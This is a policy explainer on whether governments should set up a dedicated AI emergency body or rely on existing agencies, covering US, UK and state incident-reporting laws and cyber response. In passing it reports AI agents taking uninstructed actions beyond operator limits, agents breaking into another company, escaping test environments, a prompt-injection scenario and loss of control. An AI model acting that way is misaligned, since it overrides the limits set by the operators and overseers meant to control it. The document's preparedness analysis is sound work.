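# Should governments create a dedicated AI emergency body or use existing structures?

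## What would a government have to do in an AI emergency?

An AI emergency is an event that an AI system causes or sharply worsens, that threatens serious harm, and that needs a government response within hours or days. Job losses or a slow decline in the quality of news may do more damage in the end, but they are not emergencies in this sense because they leave time for ordinary lawmaking. In an emergency there is no time for that, so somebody has to be in charge when it starts.

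Governments already have agencies and plans for floods, epidemics, cyberattacks and terrorism. They can prepare for AI emergencies by giving the AI tasks to those agencies and plans, which is called embedding. Or they can create a dedicated body, an organisation whose main task is preparing for and responding to AI emergencies, with its own staff, budget and legal mandate. Which arrangement is more suitable depends on what the government would have to do in an emergency. Calls for new institutions predate the AI incidents of 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that an international group of experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement in September 2024 urging governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness".

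### Official names in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times printed the full text of the order in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies need not rewrite documents they issued earlier. For now, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the technologies that US law defines as artificial intelligence, and that definition is broad enough to include quite ordinary prediction software. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition.

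Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities in many areas, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out. A federal notice about a "Super Intelligence incident" does not mean that such an AI exists.

The office that tests advanced AI for the US Commerce Department began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with much the same duties, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

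### Three kinds of AI emergency

In the most familiar kind of AI emergency, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Britain may have had a case in November 2026, when attackers disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautioned that this was an assessment, not a completed forensic finding. The same article reported that, more generally, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed recent AI-assisted attackers exploiting old weaknesses, with AI making their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

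A widely used AI system can also fail without being attacked. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with the US intelligence agencies, separates attacks on AI systems from unintentional failures such as user error and "data drift", where the world changes and the model's training no longer fits it. A fault that would be a nuisance at one company becomes an emergency when hospitals, banks or power companies all depend on the same model and it goes wrong for all of them on the same day.

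An emergency could also come from AI agents that act without instruction. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little supervision. In October 2026 CAISSI and two other American bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, explains that older cyber rules deal with incidents in which a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent could also cause harm without hacking, for example by making payments or moving machinery without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for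 sharing AI models, in July 2026.

"Loss of control" has a much stricter definition. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escapes its test environment but stops when an engineer shuts it off has caused a control incident, not a loss of control.

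These categories will be harder to apply in an emergency than on paper. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them. Under the American definition, the agent acted on instruction, so the event is not a control incident. A security company executive calls this a blind spot in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He has a point, because the intrusion may look the same to the victim whoever or whatever began it. A plan that picks the responsible agency by cause works only once somebody knows the cause. Several days after the DWP attack, the government had still not publicly identified the tools involved.

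### The six tasks of a response

Once an AI emergency has begun, a government has to detect it, assess it, decide what to do, act, inform the public and learn from it afterwards. Official frameworks divide the response differently. The American practices of October 2026 have five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report), and China's Emergency Response Law has four phases, from prevention to reconstruction. Dividing the middle stages more finely, as this list does, helps in deciding who should do what.

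Suppose most hospitals in a country use the same AI agent to order medicines, and one Friday evening the agent starts cancelling orders for insulin.

The government first has to detect the emergency, which is slow. Pharmacists at a few hospitals notice the cancellations, and each assumes the fault is local. Only the supplier and the company that runs the agent can see the whole pattern, so the government learns of it when one of them calls, if they know whom to call. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended a hotline with staff who can recognise an AI-related emergency, and regular interviews with employees of AI companies.

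Officials then have to work out whether someone has hacked the agent, an update has gone wrong, or the agent is doing something nobody asked for. They also need to know how many days of insulin are left. A health department can count insulin but may have nobody who can interpret the agent's logs. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that ordinary incident frameworks deal poorly with AI systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe. Responders who cannot tell how far the damage extends may suspend much more than they need to.

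By midnight, someone must decide whether to switch the agent off everywhere or block only the insulin orders. Switching it off would stop the cancellations, but pharmacists would have to order all other drugs by telephone over a weekend. Blocking only the insulin orders would cause less disruption, but it is risky if an attacker controls the agent. The decision requires both technical and medical judgement, and someone with the authority to enforce it.

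Suppose the order is to switch an agent off. The company revokes the agent's access, a cloud provider suspends the servers, and the health department moves stock between hospitals. Private firms control most of these steps, so if one refuses or is abroad, the government needs either the legal power to compel it or a way to persuade it. Restarting the agent too early is also dangerous because, as Gruetzemacher argues about far graver cases, lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices advise operators to preserve evidence, and to check that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent.

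On Saturday morning the government has to tell patients where they can get insulin and why they should not stockpile it. It also has to warn other countries whose hospitals use the agent. Public messages like these are routine and specific. When the DWP itself was attacked, it told people that payments would arrive as normal and that it would never message them for bank details, ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* reported.

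Weeks later, a review finds that the cause was a software update, which had led the agent to treat insulin as a discontinued product. The incident was a failure, though it had looked like an attack for most of the weekend. Learning means that the people who write the plans receive the review and change the plans in response. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, recommends a standing mechanism for such reviews.

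Doing one of these tasks well may achieve little if the others are missing. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report certain AI incidents, which helps with detection, but The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that "reporting is not response". Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to measure how far the parts depend on one another. They listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a set of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so lacking any one of them would make the response fail. The researchers supplied the ratings themselves, at most two per capability, and treat the numbers as tentative. The insulin case suggests the same thing on a small scale, since good log analysis on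 Friday night achieves little if nobody can authorise the shutdown.

### The machinery that already exists

In all-hazards emergency management, governments plan for the functions that emergencies have in common, such as command and public warning, whatever the cause. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal disaster response. In Britain, the Cabinet Office does the central planning, and ministers and officials meet in its crisis committee, COBR. Both countries keep lists of the capabilities a response requires. Britain tested all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, who also show how an all-hazards list can favor one type of emergency. American planners derived their list in the 2000s from 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism.

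Cyber incident response is narrower and more technical. CISA is the American civilian cyber defence agency, and its nearest British equivalent is the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to The Independent's *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief*. When attackers hit the DWP, the department turned to the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps defend government systems.

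National security coordination brings departments together when a threat involves intelligence, foreign states or the armed forces. The US National Security Council does this for the president, and Britain has its own National Security Council under the Prime Minister. A single minister can also take on part of the work. In October 2026 the British government put its security minister, Dan Jarvis, in charge of a cross-government programme against cyberattacks, including attacks from AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. Such arrangements can settle disputes between departments quickly, but they have few staff of their own to deploy.

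None of the three developed around AI. Much of the government knowledge of advanced models is in two testing bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, and neither has regulatory powers. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the budget ratio at almost six to one and reports that AISI has more than three times the staff.

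### The range of options

The smallest change would be to add AI to existing emergency plans. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for building AI incident response "into existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). This approach requires no new body, and the people in charge of other emergencies would also be in charge of AI emergencies.

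A government can also place a specialist unit inside an agency that has other work, as the NSA has done with its Super Intelligence Security Center. The unit can use the agency's lawyers, buildings and contacts, but it has to work within the agency's priorities. Wasil and colleagues suggested that an AI emergency unit might forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments, and alert national security advisers when something goes wrong.

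A coordinator is an official who aligns the work of several agencies, usually without authority over their staff or budgets. A task force gives that job to a temporary group of officials with a set assignment. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force with 120 days to produce a report, according to Eastern Eye.

A standalone agency is the largest organisational change. It has its own head, payroll and legal mandate, and exists specifically to handle AI emergencies.

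Whether to create new emergency powers is a separate choice from who leads the response, and a government can combine such powers with any of the other four options. Transformer complained in July 2026 that CAISI had some of the best technical people in Washington but that nobody was legally obliged to listen to them. A new agency without powers could end up in the same position. During the British debate over a "kill switch" in September 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a legal power for the state to shut down a malfunctioning model. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the government refused on the ground that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". If Parliament had approved the power, it could have been given to an existing minister without creating a new body.

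### How to compare the options

Six tests help distinguish these arrangements. The most obvious is expertise, which is whether the people assessing an emergency understand the AI system involved and whether the person deciding hears from them in time. Another is setup speed, the time between a government's decision and the day the arrangement could handle a real emergency, with staff in post and procedures rehearsed. Setup speed differs from response speed, though an agency that opens after an emergency is too slow on both measures.

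Knowing who is in charge matters most in the first hours of an emergency. An American developer whose AI agent breaks into another company may have a legal duty to tell CISA, and under the October practices it is also asked to inform CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily. Notifying all three does not settle which of them takes charge. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, which requires few resources.

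Duplication means paying two bodies for the same work and leaving them to argue over it. In June 2026 some US officials complained that a presidential order had directed a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some overlap is still worth having, even though it looks wasteful until it is needed, because a second body can succeed where the first fails.

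Durability is the ability to survive a change of minister, budget or political mood. CAISI's new director left within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the office still had no permanent head.

The last test is accountability, meaning that someone identifiable answers for the decisions and outsiders can check them. It can conflict with clarity. Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials were now reporting informally to a White House office. Supporters thought the move might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that political staff would alter or mute its findings. Outsiders had little way to tell who was right, because the centre had stopped publishing its research.

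## Which arrangements have been proposed or adopted?

American researchers and lawmakers have proposed many ways to organise for AI emergencies, and three states have passed laws that at least specify who receives the first report. Most of these plans put the work inside an existing department, but they differ over which one and how much new staff and authority it would need.

### Building on existing agencies

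Of these proposals, The Future Society's is the closest to embedding AI emergency response in existing agencies. It works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test whether existing AI laws would cope with a national security crisis, and it wants the United States to write playbooks for AI failures. It argues that governments already have playbooks for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but that no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. An existing agency could start writing one almost immediately, but the playbook could draw only on the information and powers the agency already has. The Future Society itself points out that no US agency can check where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, so a plan for halting a runaway model would be of limited use.

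In November 2025 CNAS proposed a larger role for an existing office, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. It would become the government's centre of technical expertise on AI and take the lead among agencies on AI risks. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group on AI and national security, which would report regularly to Congress. CISA would update its incident response playbooks with help from AI companies. Officials, companies and nonprofits would also hold joint tabletop exercises, talking through their decisions in an invented crisis.

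CNAS argues that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise in advanced AI, but lack national security expertise and have little commercial reason to manage risks to the country as a whole. It also argues that preparation protects the industry, because a badly handled AI disaster could hold back AI for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. Under its plan, companies would share information voluntarily at first, while officials draft a compulsory scheme in case that proves inadequate.

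However, leading on AI risks in ordinary times is a different job from directing an emergency response. CAISI, a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, has no obvious authority to tell a health department what to do. The plan also depends on CAISI working well, and CNAS proposed it before the centre lost two directors in 2026.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force, proposes a more detailed division of labour. "Finders" discover that a model can do something dangerous, a "coordinator" receives and sorts their reports, and "defenders" act on them. For example, if a company found that its new model could discover and exploit software weaknesses on its own, it would tell the coordinator, which would pass the report to CISA. CISA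 would confirm the finding, then arrange for the developer and infrastructure operators to use the same model to find and patch their weaknesses before attackers find them.

The coordinator would be an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the office would need $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Each type of threat would have its own working group, led by the agency that knows most about it, so the Energy Department's nuclear security agency would be a natural lead on AI and nuclear weapons. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, would handle any threat without an obvious lead agency until a more suitable one was found. If hundreds or thousands of lives were at risk, the President and the National Security Council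 system would take over coordination.

This proposal is unusually clear about who is in charge. It has a default for threats that no agency is responsible for and a rule for escalating the most serious ones, and it would require Congress to create one small office instead of an agency. But part of the case for BIS no longer holds, because the bureau was attractive as the agency already receiving developers' reports under Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists also listed CISA, the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute as possible locations, noting that companies might talk more freely to the institute because it belonged to a non-regulatory agency.

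The bigger limitation is that the system responds to dangerous capabilities, to give defenders time to prepare before anyone uses them. The insulin agent had no dangerous capability, so its supplier would have had nothing to report until the orders began to fail. By then the government would need an incident system, which the Federation of American Scientists considers valuable but treats as a separate matter.

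### A new preparedness office

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed something closer to a dedicated body: an office staffed by specialists in AI, risk management, emergency preparedness and defence. The office would forecast dangers, raise the alarm, write emergency plans and tell Congress where the government was unprepared. The proposal does not give it power to command companies or other agencies.

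The main reason given for this proposal is that warnings can get lost inside government. A junior official who hears that a new model has begun to speed up AI research dramatically may not know whom to tell. A senior official who hears the warning may dismiss it because faster research does not sound like a security threat. An AI emergency office would be the obvious place to report the warning, and its staff would understand why it mattered.

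Even so, the paper recommends building a good deal of AI emergency work into existing structures. Specialists could staff the hotlines that CISA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already run, and FEMA could add AI to its system for preparing for national disasters. The plans could be quite simple, with flowcharts, "red lines" that trigger a response, and phone numbers for contacts at AI companies and computing providers. An existing agency could write these too, though it would have to find people who know where to set the red lines.

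Akash Wasil, the paper's lead author, explained the design he had in mind in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*. His model is the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, a White House office that Congress created after COVID-19. He picks out five features to copy:

- a mandate broad enough to cover threats that no other agency owns
- the job of clarifying which agency does what
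- advice on cooperation with other countries
- regular drills
- direct access to the president, as the principal adviser on the subject

The broad mandate is probably the most useful of these for AI. Biden's order assigned AI tasks to several departments according to their expertise, but Wasil found it unclear whether any of them was responsible for autonomous agents or loss of control. The order also focused on testing models but gave the government no instructions for responding to alarming results.

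Wasil acknowledges three limits to the comparison with pandemics. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand advanced AI models. Dangerous biological research happens in regulated facilities, whereas technology companies build the most powerful AI systems with far less supervision. Pandemic threats all involve biological agents, while AI threats range from terrorists using a chatbot to systems that escape control.

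The variety of AI threats could count for or against a dedicated office. No single office will employ experts on hospitals, power grids and weapons laboratories as well as on AI, so it would depend on other agencies for most of what it needed to know. But varied threats are more likely to include some that no existing agency is responsible for, and an office with a broad mandate could handle those. Wasil contributed to both proposals, so they are better read as one argument than as two independent ones.

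Some of the gaps he and his colleagues identified have narrowed since 2024. Companies then did not have to tell the federal government about a dangerous capability they noticed outside a formal safety test. The federal reporting rule ended when Biden's order was revoked, but state laws have introduced their own reporting duties, and the October practices provide for voluntary reports to federal agencies. AI agents have also broken into real companies, so the case for preparing no longer rests on invented scenarios. The Super Intelligence Force can examine issues across departments, as the proposed office would have, but only until it delivers its report.

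*Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), a December op-ed in The Hill, suggested what that report should contain. Rob Wasinger worked in the first Trump administration, and Jianli Yang is a fellow at the Center for the National Interest, a Washington think tank. They called for protection against AI incidents severe enough to threaten human extinction, including a national early-warning system, a legal power to shut down dangerous computing in data centres, and a way to cut off dangerous foreign AI systems from American networks. The warning system would combine compulsory incident reports, independent monitoring, and intelligence from cybersecurity and infrastructure operators. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and rewards.

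Wasinger and Yang argue that nobody knows how close such a catastrophe is, and that the damage might be irreversible. They prefer a single "emergency brake" to detailed regulation, which may appeal to an administration that dislikes AI rules. They accept that the task force cannot build the system in 120 days, so they ask it to design the system and propose legislation. But they do not name a permanent body to run the system and keep monitoring its warnings after the task force reports.

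### Bills in Congress

Proposals in Congress have mainly placed AI safety work in the Commerce Department. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024) proposed an AI Safety Review Office and an under secretary of commerce for AI safety. In June 2026, a draft of the Great American AI Act would have made CAISI permanent in law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A House Science Committee text (2026) from the same month would have given the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a similar centre.

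Other lawmakers have chosen different departments. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would give emergency authority to Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If Congress passed several of these bills, it would split testing, reporting and emergency orders among three departments.

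The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would keep these tasks together in the Commerce Department. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, register large developers and receive their incident reports. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the under secretary would also license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours, a long time for such a risk, to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who alone could issue temporary emergency orders.

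The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates the new position in a one-sentence definition, which says only that the Secretary appoints the holder. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill authorises no budget and no special hiring powers. The earlier draft had offered CAISI $100 million a year and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The new official would have to set up an office and issue several sets of regulations within 180 days.

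According to the post, CAISI probably wouldn't do the job well either, but starting again would make the deadlines harder to meet. That seems right, at least if the bill provides no money. Congress could still add some, since the bill was in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Only one of these bills would create a fully standalone body. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence as part of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. New advanced systems would need federal approval before release, and people who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators.

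Sanders's office argued that a ban was necessary because companies were already losing control of their systems and had not kept their promises to slow down. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the department would monitor advanced models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. These are mostly the tasks of a regulator trying to prevent a disaster. They do not include running the response to a failure in thousands of hospitals, so even this department would not quite be a dedicated emergency body.

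The bill addresses slow setup in an unusual way, by stopping development of the most powerful systems until the department is fully staffed and has written its safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Models already in use could still cause an emergency during the pause. Opponents of AI would also have a reason to keep the department short of staff, since every vacancy would prolong the pause. The pause is unlikely to be tested soon, because the bill has poor prospects in a Republican Congress.

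### Where three states send incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by passing laws on advanced AI. Each requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic failure or a dangerous loss of control. Developers in California and Illinois report to agencies that already deal with other disasters, while New York is creating a new office inside its financial regulator.

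| State law | Who receives the reports | Is the recipient new? | Normal deadline | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | No | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Yes, inside an existing department | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | No | 72 hours | January 2028 |

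In California, AI reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the all-hazards agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. One advantage is that its staff already know how to reach hospitals, counties and the governor. However, California allows a generous 15 days for reporting, compared with 72 hours in New York, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

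Illinois chose the same kind of agency as California but set a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says that reports go to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the agency must open a reporting channel for the public as well as for developers. Developers must also send the agency a redacted copy of their independent safety audits. Officials who read the audits will know something about a company's safeguards before its first emergency.

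New York's office looks more like a dedicated body. It can write its own rules, and fees from developers will fund it, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. That income could protect it from annual state budget negotiations. Large developers must send it a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office is part of a department that supervises banks and insurers, so it will have experienced regulators close by but few people who have run a disaster response. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* noted that the law had not given the office a name.

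The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among its targets. Developers would report to the Commerce Department instead, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. The summary mentions no such option for state emergency agencies, which are the most likely to need the information quickly.

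### What happens after a report arrives

Reporting helps with detection, the first of the six tasks, but the state laws cover only part of that task. New York's reporting duty applies to companies that have trained very large general-purpose models, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not apply to a hospital software firm that builds an ordering agent on another company's model.

The company that trained the underlying model must report only some disasters. Under New York's law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. An agent that stops ordering insulin after a bad software update would not qualify, however many patients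 it harmed. Loss of control is reportable separately if it kills or injures someone. The developer may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company but hurts nobody, unless the agent deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act is broader here because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model.

Timing is another difficulty, because the insulin weekend would be over before a 72-hour deadline expired. The states set a shorter deadline for incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury. In Illinois, these must be reported to the state within 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In New York, the developer must tell an appropriate police or public safety agency within 24 hours, but still has 72 hours to tell the new AI office. The officials who know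 the most about AI could therefore hear about the worst emergencies two days after the police do. The office could avoid this by arranging for those agencies to call it immediately.

A prompt report may still contain very little information. In Illinois it has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. That is enough to open a file, but not for a duty officer to know which hospitals are affected or whether an attacker is still inside the system, and an emergency agency may have no engineers who could find out.

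After receiving a report, New York's office can share it with other state agencies, but the law does not require it to. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley. The threat of a penalty may persuade a company to report on time, but it does not stop an agent that is cancelling prescriptions. A state office would probably have to ask the federal government for technical help or to put pressure on a company based elsewhere.

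## Which AI emergencies could existing plans and agencies handle?

The federal government already has agencies to handle most of the effects an AI emergency would have on people. If an AI-assisted attack cut off a city's electricity, hospitals would need fuel for their generators, as they would after an ice storm. A virus that someone made with a chatbot's help would fill the same hospital wards as a natural one. If card payments failed, shops would need cash, whatever the cause.

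This all-hazards argument for embedding AI emergency response in existing structures is strong. Emergency managers practise on real storms and floods every year, while an organisation that handled only AI emergencies might wait a long time between serious ones. People under stress also tend to do what they have done before. A hospital manager is more likely to follow the plan she used in last winter's blackout than to find and read a new one about AI, and she can start before anyone knows what caused the emergency.

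A run of technology failures in November 2026 gives some support to this argument. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Airlines could rebook their passengers without waiting to learn the cause. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA also had failures within a few days of it. All these failures were probably not AI emergencies, as the organisations mostly blamed faulty updates and software bugs. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reported that only the NSA outage had a public link to AI, because the agency was patching a flaw whose discoverers had relied heavily on AI.

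It was harder to explain why the systems failed. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought a common cause was very unlikely but could not rule one out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, thought coincidence was improbable and suspected a shared supplier or update. An all-hazards plan helps passengers get home, but it does not establish whether the failures had a common cause, which could produce more failures if it goes undiscovered.

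The cause of an emergency matters even more while it is still active. Unlike a hurricane, which passes on its own, a faulty AI agent keeps running until someone stops it. It may also be damaging several industries at once, so repairing the harm in one is not enough.

American policy has also turned against the all-hazards approach. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), President Trump's order of March 2025, required a review of national preparedness policies to "move away from an all-hazards approach" towards a "risk-informed" one. The new approach would include a National Risk Register to measure specific dangers and guide spending on them. The order set a 90-day deadline for a resilience strategy, but the White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) about a year late, in June 2026.

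The new approach could help with AI emergencies if officials add AI failures to the register. However, the order describes the register as covering "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, and a bad software update is neither natural nor malign. Regardless of federal policy, hospitals and fire services will still use the same generators and radios for every kind of emergency.

### How the United States responds to cyberattacks

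Cyber responders come closer than disaster agencies to dealing with the source of an AI emergency. Their work follows Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016. Its text, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), divides the federal response into three main jobs that go on at the same time:

- **Threat response** means finding out who is responsible, collecting evidence and disrupting the attack. The Justice Department leads, through the FBI.
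- **Asset response** means helping victims to protect and repair their systems, and warning others with the same weakness. The Department of Homeland Security leads, through a centre that is now part of CISA.
- **Intelligence support** means working out what the attackers are doing and what the government does not yet know. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.

When attackers hit a federal agency, that agency also manages the effects on its own staff and customers. Private companies usually do the same.

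For a serious incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Any two agencies that regularly handle these incidents can ask for one, as can the National Security Council's senior committees. The directive requires one when an incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. Companies, states and foreign governments can join.

No agency in the group commands the others, because each keeps control of its own staff and equipment. The FBI might want to leave an intruder's access open for a few hours to trace him, while CISA might want to close it immediately. The directive requires them to balance the investigation against public safety and a quick return to normal, but does not specify who decides if they disagree. Policy questions go to a White House committee called the Cyber Response Group, and above that to the National Security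 Council.

The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) says that the president's cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", chairs the Cyber Response Group. The first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018, so the chair depends on whom the White House treats as the successor.

PPD-41 applies to more AI incidents than its age suggests. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it would cover an AI agent breaking into another company's servers without instructions, as well as some malfunctions.

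The directive still appears to be in force. Trump's 2025 order does not name it among the policies to review, although the order's list is not exhaustive. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which explains how agencies and companies work together under the directive, is more in need of an update. It also dates from 2016, before ChatGPT, and the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy called for an update. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024) was a draft of that update. CISA's website still described it as a draft in August 2025, and the agency does not appear to have finished it since.

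### What the AI Action Plan added

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave much of the work on AI incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. NIST was to add AI to existing response doctrine, best practices and response teams' capabilities, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. More than 400 people attended a workshop NIST held on the subject in May 2026.

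Raunak and Cihon set out two lines of work for NIST, one on attacks against AI systems and another on AI misuse and malfunction, especially where these threaten national security or public safety. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST now plans to update its standard guide to cyber incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. Part B, on misuse and malfunction, is only a possibility. NIST warns in its workshop report that response procedures for ordinary software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Workshop participants also worried that automated attacks and agent failures could move faster than human responders.

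Government exercises had a similar bias towards cybersecurity. In 2024 CISA brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for its first tabletop exercise on AI. SecurityWeek reported that the exercise covered incidents endangering the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or the systems connected to it. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Both will have helped people in government and industry get to know one another. But the first exercise's definition of an incident mostly excluded harm done by an AI system that nobody had attacked.

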